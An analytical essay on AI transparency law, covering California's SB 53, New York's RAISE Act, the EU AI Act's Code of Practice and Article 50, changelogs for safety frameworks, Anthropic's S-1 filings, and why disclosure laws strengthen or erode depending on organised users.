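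Disclosure laws are at a political disadvantage because they burden a small number of organisations that can lobby against them, while their benefits are spread over millions of people who may never hear of them. Legislators usually pass such laws after a scandal or an accident, when the companies are temporarily less able to oppose them. Once public attention moves on, the companies can look for loopholes and resist improvements, and a law that never changes becomes less useful as markets and technology change.

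Fung and colleagues found that organised users who depend on the information and will fight for it can overcome this handicap. So can disclosers who gain from the law, perhaps because it forces rivals to reveal worse results. Some food processors, for example, supported compulsory nutrition panels because they preferred one national label to differing state rules, and because a standard label helped them sell healthier products.

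US securities reporting has both kinds of support. Congress created it in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market had lost 83% of its value. The early rules were weak, and until 1963 companies didn't have to reveal which accounting methods they used. But pension funds, analysts and stock exchanges needed reliable accounts and pressed for stricter rules after each scandal, from the conglomerate mergers of the 1960s to the collapse of Enron in 2001. After Enron, companies including General Electric and Coca-Cola also helped by counting stock options as an expense before anyone required it, although this reduced their reported profits. The system still has opponents, and in September 2025 President Trump called for an end to compulsory quarterly reports.

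The law on trade union finances had neither kind of support. Since 1959, American unions have had to file annual accounts so that members can spot corruption. For decades, members could see them only by visiting a government reading room or paying for copies by the page. Few groups inside unions were independent enough of the leadership to use the accounts, and union officers gained nothing by filing them. In 1997 the Labor Department received 8,000 requests for the accounts from all sources, about one for every 1,600 union members. Most users over the years were academics or business groups. The government estimated in 2000 that a quarter of unions failed to file properly each year.

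Mandatory AI disclosure has some support from advocacy groups and at least one developer. An analysis for the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the sources of SB 53, the state's AI transparency bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, arguing that without it, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their disclosures to compete. We would expect this endorsement on economic grounds, because a company that already publishes its safety tests loses little from a law that requires it to, and gains if the law binds rivals that publish less.

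### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 calculations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Duty | Who must comply | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their tests for catastrophic risk | The public |
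| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Large developers | The public |
| Summarise the catastrophic risks of using models internally, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's emergency office, in confidence |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | The authorities |

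Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban resembles the moral duty not to deceive, but covers a much narrower subject.

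Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without supervision. The law therefore doesn't require a developer to publish that its model misreads one contract in eight, and the developer's own reasons for disclosure matter as much as they did before. Such reasons also matter for developers that the law does cover, because it only encourages them to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

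The law could also become weaker without being amended, because of how it defines a frontier model. If a developer learns to build equally capable models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, it won't have to publish reports on them. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $17 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. A company that weighed only the fine would often do better to stay silent. But a lawsuit by the state would bring bad publicity and might help other people sue, and most large companies don't treat fines as merely the price of breaking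 the law.

California had considered much heavier penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual independent audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing costs for a first violation. If the computing cost $1 billion, the fine could have reached $100 million.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, but outsiders can look for violations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and didn't require them for that model. The group could make this complaint only because the framework was public and the law bound OpenAI to follow it. That legal duty also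 gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises. According to another California Legislature analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for what a framework must contain.

### New York and Washington

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

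Congress could override both laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a federal law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but a federal law could displace one, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Developers could therefore lose their state duties without gaining equivalent federal ones. For incident reports, SB 53 lets developers follow a federal rule instead if California judges it at least as strict.

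### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the act.

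Signatories to the Code must give the EU's AI Office each update to their safety framework within five business days, and review the framework at least once a year. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code is therefore a more reliable source of information for regulators than for the public. Fines under the act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion.

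Article 50 of the act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, protects users directly. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Other parts cover deepfakes and require companies that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output so software can detect it. In 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market a few extra months to add these marks, and postponed many of the act's rules on high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028.

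Companies will presumably keep labelling chatbots because Article 50 is law, even though an AI label did not reduce a campaign chatbot's influence in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. The two researchers suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how. Those rules don't cover chatbots, and a similar rule for persuasive chatbots would have to be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could otherwise lie about its purpose.

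### Explaining a change and listing every change

Both California and the EU regulate revisions to safety frameworks, but a company can satisfy either rule without telling readers what it changed. California requires a justification for the revision. The EU Code requires a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, but a company can write it in general terms.

Suppose a developer's new framework adds several safeguards and drops a promise that outsiders will test every model before release. The developer explains that it has "updated its approach to testing in light of experience". This gives a reason for the revision, but readers couldn't tell from it that the promise was dropped. A duty to list every material change would require an entry such as "Removed the promise of outside testing before release".

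Zhu found that companies' own accounts failed to fully identify 64% of material changes, and proposes such a duty. Companies would list each change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment. They could also publish a redline, a copy that marks every edit. Zhu examined one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, in which five of 61 commitments had changed materially. The redline showed all five, but the two written summaries published with it failed to fully identify two.

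A longer explanation is not an adequate substitute for a list of changes. Across eight revisions, companies failed to identify a smaller share of their changes when their accounts contained more separate items. That share was only weakly related to the number of words. Eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship precisely, but it makes sense that a list would tell readers more than an essay.

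A duty to list changes would also be hard to oppose on commercial grounds. The old and new frameworks are both public, so rivals could already find the changes by comparing the two. Making the list would take a little staff time and might embarrass the company. The duty would not stop a company from weakening its promises, and a company could bury an important change among hundreds of trivial edits, so the list should identify the changes that matter.

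Readers also need the old versions to check a list of changes. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has an itemised changelog that goes beyond what California requires. But by the time of Zhu's study, Anthropic had removed the framework's three earlier versions from the website that hosts it, so outsiders could read Anthropic's description of the changes but not verify it.

### What a company owes its investors

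A company that sells shares to the American public takes on another duty to disclose, which is not specific to AI. It must file a registration statement that describes its business, finances and main risks. Investors can sue if the statement is false or omits something important, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake.

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. In it, the company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) followed a week later and, according to Rijo, added a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's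 definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic had said only that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. The amendment, though meant for people buying shares, therefore gave the public a franker statement about a safety threshold. METR published its assessment of the same acceleration three days later, so Anthropic may have amended the filing partly because investors were about to learn the news anyway. But leaving the warning out would also have been risky, because investors could sue over the filing.

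A developer may play down a danger in a system card to reassure customers. In a prospectus, the threat of investor lawsuits gives it a reason to do the opposite, because each warning offers some protection against a later claim that it hid the danger. Companies therefore list almost everything that could go wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls most such filings repetitive boilerplate that no one will read, though he thinks the important parts still count. He also thinks Anthropic's filing played down the danger of AI quite a lot and mentioned existential risk only briefly.

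The filing system does make revisions easier to follow. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and anyone can still compare it with the earlier versions on the regulator's website. But the regulator doesn't check that the contents are true, as the filings state on their covers.

Companies also owe this duty to investors, and what they must disclose depends on what matters to those investors. A fault that could ruin the company belongs in a prospectus, but one that harms other people without much affecting the share price may not. Developers that stay private can avoid most of these requirements.

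### Does compulsory disclosure inform anyone?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure is one of the most common forms of regulation and one of the least successful. For it to work, legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and people have to read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Failure at any step defeats the purpose. People also face too many disclosures, from mortgage papers to software terms, to study each one, so a form that would help on its own becomes useless among so many others.

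Supporters of disclosure accept some of this. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 disclosure policies and found that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant to help.

One reply is that a disclosure can work even if few people read it. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release. Most residents never looked at the figures, but journalists and campaigners used them to rank the worst polluters, and large companies such as Monsanto promised deep cuts. Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. Companies estimated the figures themselves and could change their methods without notice, so the true fall may have been smaller.

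This reply works better for safety frameworks than for chatbot labels. Researchers, regulators and rival developers have the time and knowledge to use a framework. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly criticise disclosures to ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, and the disclosures in Article 50 fit that description well.

Another reply is that people may be entitled to information whether or not they use it. But that doesn't justify a form so long that nobody could find the important fact in it, because the people entitled to that fact still haven't received it.

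Their most troubling objection for AI is that legislators choose disclosure because it is cheap and offends few people, and then feel less need for stronger rules. California fits this fairly well, since the state dropped compulsory audits and kept disclosure. But the stricter bill had already failed, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all.

### When political support fades

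In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission voted three to two to make listed companies disclose their climate risks and many large ones disclose their emissions. It argued that investors needed consistent and comparable information. Companies and Republican-led states sued, and the commission suspended the rule while the courts considered it. In March 2025, after the change of government, the commission voted to stop defending the rule, which its acting chair called "costly and unnecessarily intrusive" and which never took effect.

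The EU narrowed a law that was already in force. Its 2022 directive on sustainability reporting would eventually have required about 50,000 companies to report on their effects on people and the environment. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it, mainly to reduce costs and help European companies compete. The EU first postponed the deadlines for companies that had not yet started reporting. The final version, adopted in early 2026, generally covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which exempts well over 80% of those originally covered.

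Most of the companies that the EU released from the directive had never had to report under it, and no American company had reported under the climate rule. Nobody had built a business or a campaign around those reports, so few people lost information they were already using. This fits Fung and colleagues' explanation and suggests that a disclosure law is weakest in its first years. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the RAISE Act does not yet apply.

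Even long-standing disclosure rules are not fully protected from repeal. American companies have filed a workforce form since 1966, and the agency that collects it has proposed ending it even though it has many users. If a government is hostile enough, organised users may only be able to delay a repeal or reverse it later.

### Do the legislators' reasons matter?

The older American laws don't follow the pattern we would expect if the erosion hypothesis also applied to laws. Under that hypothesis, laws defended as ways to build trust would be more vulnerable than laws defended as rights, because rights don't depend on results.

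| Information disclosed | Legislators' main reasons | Organised users | Result by 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Protecting investors and restoring confidence | Pension funds, analysts, stock exchanges | Expanded after repeated scandals |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex and area | Ending discrimination | Community groups, bank regulators | Expanded |
| Toxic releases | Communities' right to know, and safety | Environmental groups | Expanded |
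| Nutrition | Public health | Health charities, consumer groups | Mixed |
| Union finances | Preventing corruption and protecting members' rights | Very few | Hardly improved |

Whether a law had organised users predicts its results better than the legislators' reasons do. Legislators justified the most successful law largely in terms of confidence and the weakest partly in terms of rights. Five laws are too few to prove this pattern. The reasons could also have had an indirect effect, because groups may be more willing to organise around a right than around a technical rule.

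Calling disclosure a right didn't always protect it from later governments either. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency let more factories file a shorter form about their toxic releases. Congress restored the stricter rule in 2009, after political control had changed.

A right is better protected if it is part of a constitution. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees people access to the data that organisations hold about them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let organisations refuse some access requests as abusive, but abolishing the right itself would require the agreement of every member state. Constitutional rights can also work against disclosure. That month, a US appeals court suspended a California law requiring climate risk reports while it considered business groups' argument that the law violated their freedom of speech.

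The new AI laws rest mostly on instrumental reasons. In SB 53, California's legislators wrote that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that reporting is necessary to protect the public. They didn't claim that people are owed the information. The act mentions the public's constitutional right of access to official records only because it limits that right by keeping incident reports confidential. The EU's AI Act has mixed aims, including protecting fundamental rights and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. Its Article 50 most resembles a right, since it entitles each user to information whether or not it changes what they do.
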